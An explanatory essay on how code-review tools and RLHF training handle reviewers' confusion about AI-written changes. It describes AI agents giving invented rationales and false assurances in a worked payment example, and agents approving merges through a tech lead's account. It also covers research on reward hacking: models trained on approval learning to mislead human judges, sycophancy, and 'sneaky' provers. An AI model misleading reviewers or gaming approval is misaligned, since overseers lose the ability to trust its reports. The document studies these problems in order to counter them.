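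The researchers then showed an animated demonstration to 43 practitioners, who rated the chunk view 3.91 on a five-point scale, the file view 3.69 and the overview 3.50. Several respondents wrote that chunks helped understanding even when they couldn't be applied separately, and 63% expected to spend less effort on review overall. But the participants were watching a video rather than reviewing code, the AI's comments were fixed in advance, and 35% of the participants had attended the earlier workshops. The ratings therefore show that developers like the idea, but not that it helps them understand more.

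The prototype also has no place for reviewers to record what they understood. Its signals describe the code's risk and an AI's opinion of it. Heander and colleagues think this is the right emphasis because they see knowing where to spend effort as the central difficulty, and trouble with comprehension as mostly a result of it. In JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026), members of the team call understanding what changed "the easy part". That may be true of what the new lines do, but it is less convincing about why they do it. A reviewer who learns that the retry code is risky still has to understand it, and approval from the AI judge could even give a confused reviewer a reason to stop trying to.

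The two ideas work well together, though. The reviewer could mark each chunk, for example as "understood", "unable to follow" or "not read". The form would also need a mark for the change as a whole, because a reviewer can understand the retry code and the ledger code separately without seeing what happens when a retry interrupts a ledger write.

### "Not yet understood" as the default

On most forms, a reviewer can approve work with one click without having done anything else. A team could instead mark every part "not yet understood" by default and block the merge until somebody changes the marks. This helps prevent approval out of haste or habit. It won't catch confusion that reviewers don't notice in themselves, since they will change the marks in good faith.

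Teams that use Gerrit can build most of this themselves, because Gerrit lets projects define their own labels. The exact syntax varies between versions, but a label might look like this:

```ini
[label "Understanding"]
  function = MaxWithBlock
  value = -1 Unable to follow
  value = 0 Not yet understood
  value = +1 Could explain this change
  defaultValue = 0
  ignoreSelfApproval = true
```

With `MaxWithBlock`, nobody can merge the change until at least one reviewer votes +1, and a single −1 stops it. Because reporting confusion can block the change, reviewers may be reluctant to do it. With `MaxNoBlock`, the change still needs a +1 but a −1 doesn't stop it, so one capable reviewer can clear a change that confuses a newcomer, even if the newcomer was right to be confused. `MaxWithBlock` therefore seems better for payment code and `MaxNoBlock` for routine work. By default, Gerrit drops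 votes when the author uploads new code, so reviewers have to look again.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, built a stricter version called Consensus Control, which blocks approval until the reviewer has evidence for each promise made about a change. In their demonstration, an agent has altered 17 files of a quiz game. One promise is that every question comes with exactly three hints. Beside this promise, the reviewer sees the relevant code, with notes explaining that the program adds missing hints but leaves extra ones alone. The reviewer can then ask specifically where the program enforces the upper limit. The tests haven't run, so the reviewer can reject the change or request an update but can't approve it. An authorised reviewer can waive a requirement, but the waiver goes on record.

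Ten researchers and developers tried the system for three days on their own projects. They reported that they understood agents' changes more clearly and quickly, but the study didn't test whether they did. The same ten people judged two cases in each of three written formats, which ranged from plain source fragments to an organised record with the links between parts. Of their 60 answers, 58 were fully correct. The other two came from one person, who read the word "adequate" differently from the scorers. Nobody proposed approving an unsafe change.

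These results are little evidence of whether the system helps. People did almost perfectly with plain fragments, so the better-organised formats had little room to improve on them. Both cases also called for intervention, so a participant who objected to everything would have been right both times. Participants rated mental demand nearly the same in all three formats, at 47 to 48 out of 100. Wang and colleagues present the study as preliminary and call for harder cases next. They also warn that a polished review screen can create false confidence.

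A default only works if the merge depends on it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the change goes ahead, from a gate that controls what can happen next. Even a real gate can fail. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a twelve-week study of a financial technology startup that required approval from somebody other than the author. Of the 263 merges after the rule took effect, 71 were approved only by an agent using the tech lead's account. The Gerrit label above has a related gap. It ignores a vote by whoever uploaded the change, but if the agent uploads under its own account, the engineer who started the agent can still vote.

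### Hidden votes and pooled counts

When a change has several reviewers, a tool can hide earlier votes from each reviewer until they have voted. This addresses pluralistic ignorance and deference to senior colleagues. CoRL similarly tells its reviewers to form their own assessment of a paper before any discussion. The drawback is that reviewers may all spend twenty minutes on a question that one of them has already settled. A tool could hide the verdicts but show answered questions, without showing who asked them.

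Leaving out names makes admitting confusion less shameful and less risky to a reviewer's reputation. In the experiments described earlier, people asked for help sooner when they had more anonymity. But leaving out names gives little anonymity in a small group. If the form shows that one of two reviewers couldn't follow a change, the other reviewer knows who it was. A monthly count for the whole team hides individuals much better, and confused reviewers would see from it that they aren't alone, but it doesn't get anybody's question answered.

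At conferences, authors usually don't learn who reviewed their paper, but the area chair does. This compromise would also suit code review. One coordinator on a software team could see who filed each confusion report, pass the questions on without names, and give reviewers credit for good reports. Colleagues may still recognise someone's writing style, and anonymity wouldn't protect reviewers from a coordinator who controls their promotions.

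### An explanation or a quiz before approval

None of these features helps much with confusion that reviewers haven't noticed. For that, the form has to make them use their understanding. Trying to explain something exposes the illusion of explanatory depth, so the simplest approach is a box where reviewers explain the work in two or three sentences. The *Reviewing Guidelines* for ICDAR, a conference on document analysis, ask reviewers to summarise the paper and its key ideas in their own words. This is a fairly weak test, because a reviewer could write a decent summary from the abstract alone, or from an agent's description of its pull request.

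A question about a case that the description doesn't mention is harder to bluff. A quiz could also ask how the reviewer would modify the code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete a task but left them understanding the code less well. When they later had to extend the code without the agent, most of their advantage disappeared. A quiz could test for this gap in understanding on a small scale by asking which line the reviewer would change to make the shop wait a minute instead of thirty seconds.

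Some review interfaces explain the AI's work to reviewers instead of asking reviewers to explain it. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 participants reviewed code changes with AI explanations built into the page, or with only the AI's recommendation, and then answered questions about how much they trusted what they had seen. Trust is a poor measure here because an explanation that raises trust without improving understanding would lead reviewers to approve more work without saying that they don't understand it.

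Reviewers on the team from the earlier examples understand 600 of 1,000 changes and would silently approve the other 400. Suppose they take a quiz on each change, and pass 90% of the time when they understand it and 30% of the time when they don't.

| | Approved | Of which flawed | Flaw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent approval, no quiz | 976 | 26 | 2.7% |
| Honest reports, half the confusion noticed | 776 | 16 | 2.1% |
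| Quiz, no honest reports | 638 | 11 | 1.8% |

Even this rough quiz does better than having reviewers report all the confusion they notice, if they notice only half of it. But it also holds back 338 changes, including about 58 that reviewers understood and wanted to approve, so it is impractical to use on every change. Somebody also has to write good questions. An AI could write them and run the code to get the answers, but it shouldn't be the agent that wrote the change, because that agent may overlook the same case twice.

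### Reading time and gaze

A tool could also look for confusion without asking reviewers about it. It might record how long each file was on the screen, or use a camera to track which lines the reviewer keeps returning to. In principle, this could reveal confusion that reviewers hide or haven't noticed.

A very short review time shows that the reviewer didn't read the whole change, since nobody can read 600 lines in forty seconds. Long times are harder to interpret, because a reviewer who spends half an hour on a file may be confused, careful or away from their desk. Suppose a tool flags reviewers as seeming confused on 70% of the changes they don't understand and 20% of those they do. For the same team, it would flag 280 changes correctly and 120 wrongly, so three in ten flags would go to reviewers who understood the code.

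The privacy objection is serious because gaze recordings could reveal tiredness, distraction or a health problem as well as confusion, and a manager could use them in a performance review. Reviewers would then have more reason to fear looking slow, a fear that keeps many of them quiet. They could also deliberately distort the recordings by scrolling slowly.

A more defensible version would use only reading time, keep the data on the reviewer's own computer and show the result to nobody else. It might remind the reviewer that they spent eight seconds on the retry file and offer to mark it "not read". A wrong flag would then only briefly annoy the reviewer.

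### A 600-line change to payment code

Suppose Chloe asks an agent to make the online shop's payments more reliable. The agent submits 600 lines across twelve files, and all the tests pass. Ana and Ben review the change on a form that combines several of these features. The form divides the change into five parts, each initially marked "not yet understood", and includes a prediction question for the riskiest part. Ana and Ben can't see each other's marks until both have finished.

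*Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that after an agent's session ends, reviewers have no colleague to question, so Chloe must answer for the change, as in the earlier protocol. Omar is responsible for the shop's agreements with banks and card companies and has the final say on payment code.

| Part | Lines | Ana | Ben | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying | 250 | Unable to follow: which lines change behaviour? | Understood | Chloe splits it |
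| Ledger | 40 | Unable to follow: why every seventh order? | Unable to follow: same question | Chloe gives the reason |
| Refunds | 90 | Understood | Doesn't know the card companies' rules | Omar reviews it |
| Retries | 120 | Understood, but failed the prediction | Unable to follow: where does it store past attempts? | Chloe explains it, or Omar rejects it |
| Tests | 100 | Understood | Understood | Nobody |

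Ana has trouble with the tidying because too much is going on at once, so a longer explanation wouldn't help. Chloe has the agent resubmit it as two pull requests, one with 235 lines that only rename things and one with 15 lines that change how the shop rounds prices. Ben had missed the rounding change when he sincerely marked the part as understood.

Both reviewers can see what the ledger code does but not why, so they need a rationale. The agent tells Chloe that writing on every seventh order spreads the load. She can't find anything about load in her request or the project's documents, and says so. The reviewers ask her to remove the condition, because a plausible explanation given afterwards doesn't establish why the code was written that way.

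Ben doesn't know the card companies' rules well enough to review the refund code. Rewriting the code wouldn't fix that, and Ana may not know the rules any better than he does. Omar compares the code with the rules and marks it as understood.

The prediction question for the retries is how many times the shop charges a customer if its server restarts during the thirty-second wait. Ana answers "once". When the form runs the case, the customer pays twice, because the program doesn't store past attempts and has no record of the first one after the restart. Ben had written that he couldn't find where the program stored them. Chloe, relying on the agent's explanations in both her replies, says only that the wait prevents double charges. Omar rejects the 120 lines and asks for a version that saves each attempt before it contacts the bank.

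On an ordinary form, Ana might have approved the whole change and Ben might have followed her. With this form, an auditor can see a year later that Omar, not Ben, vouched for the refund rules. Tests are merged or left out together with the code they cover. The process takes longer than two clicks, which is reasonable for code that handles money but too slow for a spelling correction.

### Boxes ticked without thought

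Reviewers who approve work without thinking may also tick "understood" without thinking. Yu and colleagues found that, among reviewers who had worked with more than one agent, approval rates rose by similar amounts for each agent, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points. This suggests that the reviewers had formed a habit of approving, rather than that one agent's code had improved, although the researchers stress that they had too little data for a proper test.

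Free-text answers can be unreliable too, because an AI may have written them. Heander and colleagues received 97 responses to their survey about reviewing AI code and flagged 54 as AI-generated, based on signs such as completion time and similarity to other answers. Reviewers may also use AI to answer a quiz. If that help lets people who don't understand a change pass 90% of the time, the flaw rate is 2.7%, the same as with no quiz.

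If every reviewer automatically ticks a box labelled "I could explain this change", the record becomes more misleading than it was with "LGTM". A careful auditor might not rely on "LGTM" because it is vague, but "I could explain this change" is a definite claim.

Part of the answer is to use the extra fields rarely. Filling in four boxes on each of 1,000 changes, at fifteen seconds a box, takes a team nearly 17 hours, and people will soon stop reading them. In the same time, the team could spend ten minutes on explanation and prediction for each of the 100 riskiest changes. Wang and colleagues likewise send only consequential changes through their full process and leave other edits on the ordinary path. A simple rule for choosing these changes, such as "anything in the payments folder", is better than leaving the choice to reviewers, who often don't know which changes need a closer look.

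The form should also ask questions where a thoughtless answer can turn out to be wrong. For example, it can ask reviewers to predict what the code will do, which somebody can test by running it. Ticking "understood" can't be tested this way, so the team can use the private check described earlier on a few of these ticks each month. It can also plant changes that nobody could follow. If reviewers tick "understood" as often on those as on clear changes, the team learns nothing from the box and should remove it.

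## What to do with confusion reports when approvals train a model

A developer may use the review history to train the next version of the agent. If each approval counts as a success, a reviewer who approves a change without saying they didn't understand it makes the agent slightly more likely to write similar changes. The developer also has to decide how much a confusion report counts in training, which affects whether the agent learns to write clearly.

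### How judgments become a reward

Many developers train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In the usual version, people see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices by giving each response a score. If two responses have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is

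1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means a 73% chance. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so its responses score higher. The reward model stands in for people at this stage, so any weakness in their judgment carries over. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to these methods, warns that people may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

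Code approvals can serve the same purpose. The developer labels each approved change 1 and each rejected change 0, and the reward model learns to predict the chance of approval.

### An example in which obscure work wins

Suppose an agent can write its changes in a clear style or an obscure one. The clear ones are flawed 20% of the time. Reviewers catch every flaw in them, so they approve the other 80%.

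The model's obscure changes are flawed 30% of the time, and reviewers understand only a third of them. Out of 300 obscure changes, reviewers understand 100, reject the 30 flawed ones and approve the other 70. They also approve the 200 they don't understand, 60 of which are flawed, so they approve 270 in total, or 90%.

The obscure style is worse but earns the higher reward. It would still earn more if almost 60% of obscure changes were flawed, because reviewers understand only a third of those changes and reject flawed ones only within that third.

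Now suppose the reviewers report their confusion about those 200 changes.

| What happens to the 200 changes | Score for clear work | Score for obscure work |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers silently approve them | 80% | 90% |
| Reviewers report them, and a report earns nothing | 80% | 23% |
| Reviewers report them, and the developer drops them from training | 80% | 70% |

If a confusion report earns the model no reward, obscure work has 70 successes out of 300. If the developer leaves the reported changes out of training, obscure work has 70 successes out of 100, which is its true success rate. Clear work does better in both cases.

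### Problems with both rules

Giving the agent no reward when a reviewer reports confusion strongly encourages it to be clear, but also treats work that is hard to understand as if it had failed. Code that handles two payments at once may be difficult to follow however well the agent writes it. A crude approach that reviewers always understand but that works only half the time would score 50%, more than twice as much as an approach that works 70% of the time but often confuses reviewers.

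The score also depends on the reviewer. Reviewers who understand two thirds of the obscure changes would give them 47% instead of 23%, although the code is the same. A developer could reduce this problem by comparing only changes that the same person reviewed, or by estimating each reviewer's skill. *Users as Annotators* (2025) similarly proposes using the past choices of people who compare chatbots to estimate how attentive they are, since attentive users should favour the stronger of two models more often. For code reviewers, a developcould estimate skill using planted changes. Difficulty validation would also help if a report counted against a change only when other capable reviewers couldn't follow it either.

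Dropping the reported changes is fairer to difficult work and depends less on the reviewers' skill, but it gives the agent no reason to write more clearly. It also gives the right score only if flaws are equally common in the changes reviewers understand and the ones they don't. Suppose 10% of the changes they understand are flawed, and 40% of the ones they don't. Obscure work is still flawed 30% of the time overall, but its score rises to 90%. Training could push an agent to write its least reliable changes obscurely, because a change that nobody understands can't lower its score.

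Both rules also depend on reviewers noticing that they are confused. If they notice only half of their confusion, they report 100 of the obscure changes that confuse them and approve the other 100. Obscure work then scores 57% if a report earns nothing, but 85% if the developer drops the reported changes, which puts it ahead of clear work again. In this example, dropping reported changes favours clear work only if reviewers notice more than three quarters of their confusion.

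A reasonable compromise is to keep a reported change out of training until someone who understands it has judged it, and to subtract a small penalty for the report. If second reviewers understood all 200 changes, obscure work would score 70% before the penalty. A penalty of a tenth of an approval per report would lower that to 63%. The agent would then have some reason to be clear without losing all credit for difficult work. This approach takes second reviewers' time and fails for work that nobody available can follow.

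### Ties, doubts and "cannot judge"

Developers already have to decide what to do when people comparing two responses can't choose between them. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers often give only partial reasons, or none, in their technical reports for how they collect human judgments.

Many developers drop the unclear cases. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives Llama 3 and Qwen2 as examples of models whose developers trained them on pairs with a clear winner. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) kept 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons after discarding ties, although those ties came from a fixed rule rather than from undecided people. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response only 68%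 of the time. The researchers then tested their models only on pairs where people had called one response "much better".

Chen and colleagues found a way to use ties in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Adding near-ties to ordinary DPO made the model worse at translation and summarisation, but versions of DPO that give ties their own probability avoided this. One version follows the statisticians Rao and Kupper, who supposed that judges declare a tie when the difference is too small for them to perceive. When a pair is tied, training pulls the scores of its two outputs together.

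That is sensible for two translations of similar quality, but it would be a mistake for two proofs the judge couldn't follow, because one might be correct and the other nonsense.

Even an ordinary tie is hard to interpret. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. Draws were 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, while the gap between the two models' ratings made little difference. Many draws therefore probably mean that both answers were fine. But users who couldn't tell which answer was better had no separate button to say so.

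*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) comes closer to recording confusion. Its annotators could choose "Tie" or a separate option, "Both bad / cannot judge". But that second option doesn't show whether an annotator thought both answers were bad or couldn't judge them. A developer should give bad answers low scores and send answers that an annotator couldn't judge to another one.

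Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often give ratings without holding a real view, partly to avoid appearing ignorant. They cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the pattern of answers. They also examined 44 cases in which someone had given the same chatbot response very different scores at different times, and judged that 57% reflected no real preference. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

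Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding such ratings or giving them less weight, but this can shift the results in one direction. In a dataset about harmful requests, the less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the others, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained on the remaining ratings would be better.

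Forcing a choice can also skew the answers. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the "uncertain" option from a set of questions for language models, and almost all of the uncertain answers became "yes". People may behave differently, but developers increasingly use language models as judges too.

Another approach is to infer uncertainty from disagreement between reviewers. The reward models in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) predict a spread of scores as well as an average, and learn from data in which several people judged the same pair. This wouldn't detect silent approval, because reviewers who all approve a change that none of them understood still agree with each other.

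### What happened when researchers trained for approval

In the example above, training favours obscure work because of the arithmetic. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found a similar effect in real models. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages, with an argument for each answer, and to write programs. Before and after the training, people judged whether the work was correct. 35 experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes per question. 10 students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could write and run their own tests.

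The training used automatic stand-ins for human approval. For the questions, one reward model was trained on human judgments of similar arguments and another on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
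|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) puts the change in correctness in the Chatbot Arena case at −1.8 points.

The judges of the programs spent slightly longer on the work after the model's training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being lazy. But the wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic than before. Judges found them hard to follow and relied on tests instead, which the programs often passed. One program passed all four of a judge's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

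The judges could answer "unsure", but the pay discouraged it. On the programming task, they earned $2 for "unsure", while a fully confident answer earned $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong. A judge with no idea would make $5 on average by guessing. Wen and colleagues set the pay this way deliberately, so we can't use their figures to estimate how often judges would have admitted they were confused. They also counted "unsure" as not approving, but the answer didn't affect the training.

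When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the increase in wrong work that people accepted was much smaller. On the questions, however, the arguments were generally unconvincing and led judges to choose "unsure". So training on correctness removed much of the pressure to persuade people but didn't make the work clear.

These models were small by current standards, and the judges had little time. But over-training for approval has also affected a widely used product. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely flattering. When a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, it replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

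### Training models to be easier to check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train directly for clarity. They first trained a model on school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people became slower and less accurate at checking them.

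Kirchner and colleagues then set up a game between two models. The *prover* writes solutions, and a much smaller *verifier*, typically about a thousandth of its size, estimates whether each one is correct. The training repeats two steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including solutions that the prover wrote in earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. In its "helpful" role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In its "sneaky" role, it earns rewards for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

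The sneaky role gives the verifier practice at rejecting persuasive mistakes, so the helpful prover can't rely on the same tricks. The hope was that solutions a weak model can check would also be easier for people to check.

To test this, 75 people made 15,983 judgments of solutions, spending at most 45 seconds on each. As training progressed, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct, but less often correct than those of the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

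The judges could answer only "True" or "False" and were told to guess if they ran out of time, so the experiment measured whether they could detect errors, but not whether they felt confused. In a smaller pilot, the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, and people's accuracy did not improve significantly. The pilot had design flaws, but it does not support the idea that convincing work is automatically easy to check.

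Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report the legibility tax as a drop in accuracy from 80% to 60%, and suggest splitting the prover's job between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution to make it easier to check without changing the answer. On school maths, the solver reached 57.0% accuracy and the translator's rewrites 56.9%, while a prover trained in roughly the original way reached 22.3%. The rewritten solutions looked shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could check them more reliably.

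For code, a translator could turn an agent's working program into one with smaller functions and stated reasons. Tests would then have to confirm that the behaviour hadn't changed. A verifier is also harder to train for code than for school maths, where every problem has a known answer.

Researchers define "legible" differently. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) contrasts Kirchner and colleagues' definition, based on whether a weaker checker can reject bad work, with another based on whether a person can read and follow the reasoning. It also points out that reasoning can be coherent at each step and still skip something that only a stronger model could fill in. A reviewer might find such work easy to follow and miss the gap.

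### Clearer work or more convincing work

An agent trained to avoid confusion reports could learn to write more clearly, but it could also learn to make people feel that they understand when they don't. In the example, an agent that switches from obscure work to clear work scores 80%. If it instead keeps its work obscure but adds explanations that stop reviewers from noticing their confusion, they file no reports and approve 90%. The agent therefore scores higher by misleading reviewers than by writing clearly, whether the developer drops confusion reports or gives them no reward.

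Explanations can improve real understanding too. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people a model's answer to a yes-or-no question, then asked them to predict its answer to a related one and rate their confidence. People predicted more accurately when they also saw the model's explanation. Because each prediction was either right or wrong, Hong and Roth could measure understanding separately from confidence.

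A study that measures only how well people feel they understand can't show whether they understand more. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that AI-written explanations of technical charts raised people's *perceived* understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust by 0.26. The explanations may well have helped, but reassuring, useless explanations could produce the same ratings.

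Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether people could tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. They gave high-school graduates eight hard science and maths problems with the AI's answers, half of them wrong. People who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the right ones and 53% (calculated from the published accuracy) of the wrong ones. With an argument in favour of each answer, people accepted 75% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones. With arguments for and against, people accepted 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones.

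Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanations helped people tell the difference. Each group had 25 people, so the differences between groups could easily be due to chance, and people who saw the model's full reasoning were just as accurate overall. Still, it would be easy to have an agent list the strongest reasons to doubt its change and see whether reviewers catch more flaws.

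To find out what training on confusion reports has done, a developer should measure reported understanding and tested understanding separately. It could give the same 100 tasks to the agent before and after training, and assign the results at random to reviewers who don't know which version wrote them. Each reviewer marks the change "understood" or "unable to follow", and then predicts what it does in an awkward case that the agent's explanation doesn't mention. Everyone makes a prediction, including those who are sure they understood. The results might look like this:

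| | Marked "understood" | Correct predictions among those |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 36 |
| After training, if the work is clearer | 80 | 72 |
| After training, if it only feels clearer | 80 | 40 |

Confusion reports fall from 60 to 20 in both of the last two rows. But of the reviewers who say they understood, 10% fail the test when the work is clearer, the same as before training, and half fail when it only feels clearer.

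The developer should also plant flaws in some of the changes and track how many of those changes reviewers approve. If confusion reports fall while approvals of flawed work rise, as they did in Wen and colleagues' experiment, the training has probably made the work more persuasive. The developer should check that the agent still completes its tasks, because reviewers will also report less confusion if the agent stops attempting difficult work.

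The developer shouldn't use these test results as a reward. If they do, the agent may learn to explain only the kinds of cases that the test covers, much as the programs in Wen and colleagues' study passed the simple tests that people tend to write. People not involved in the training should write new cases for each round.
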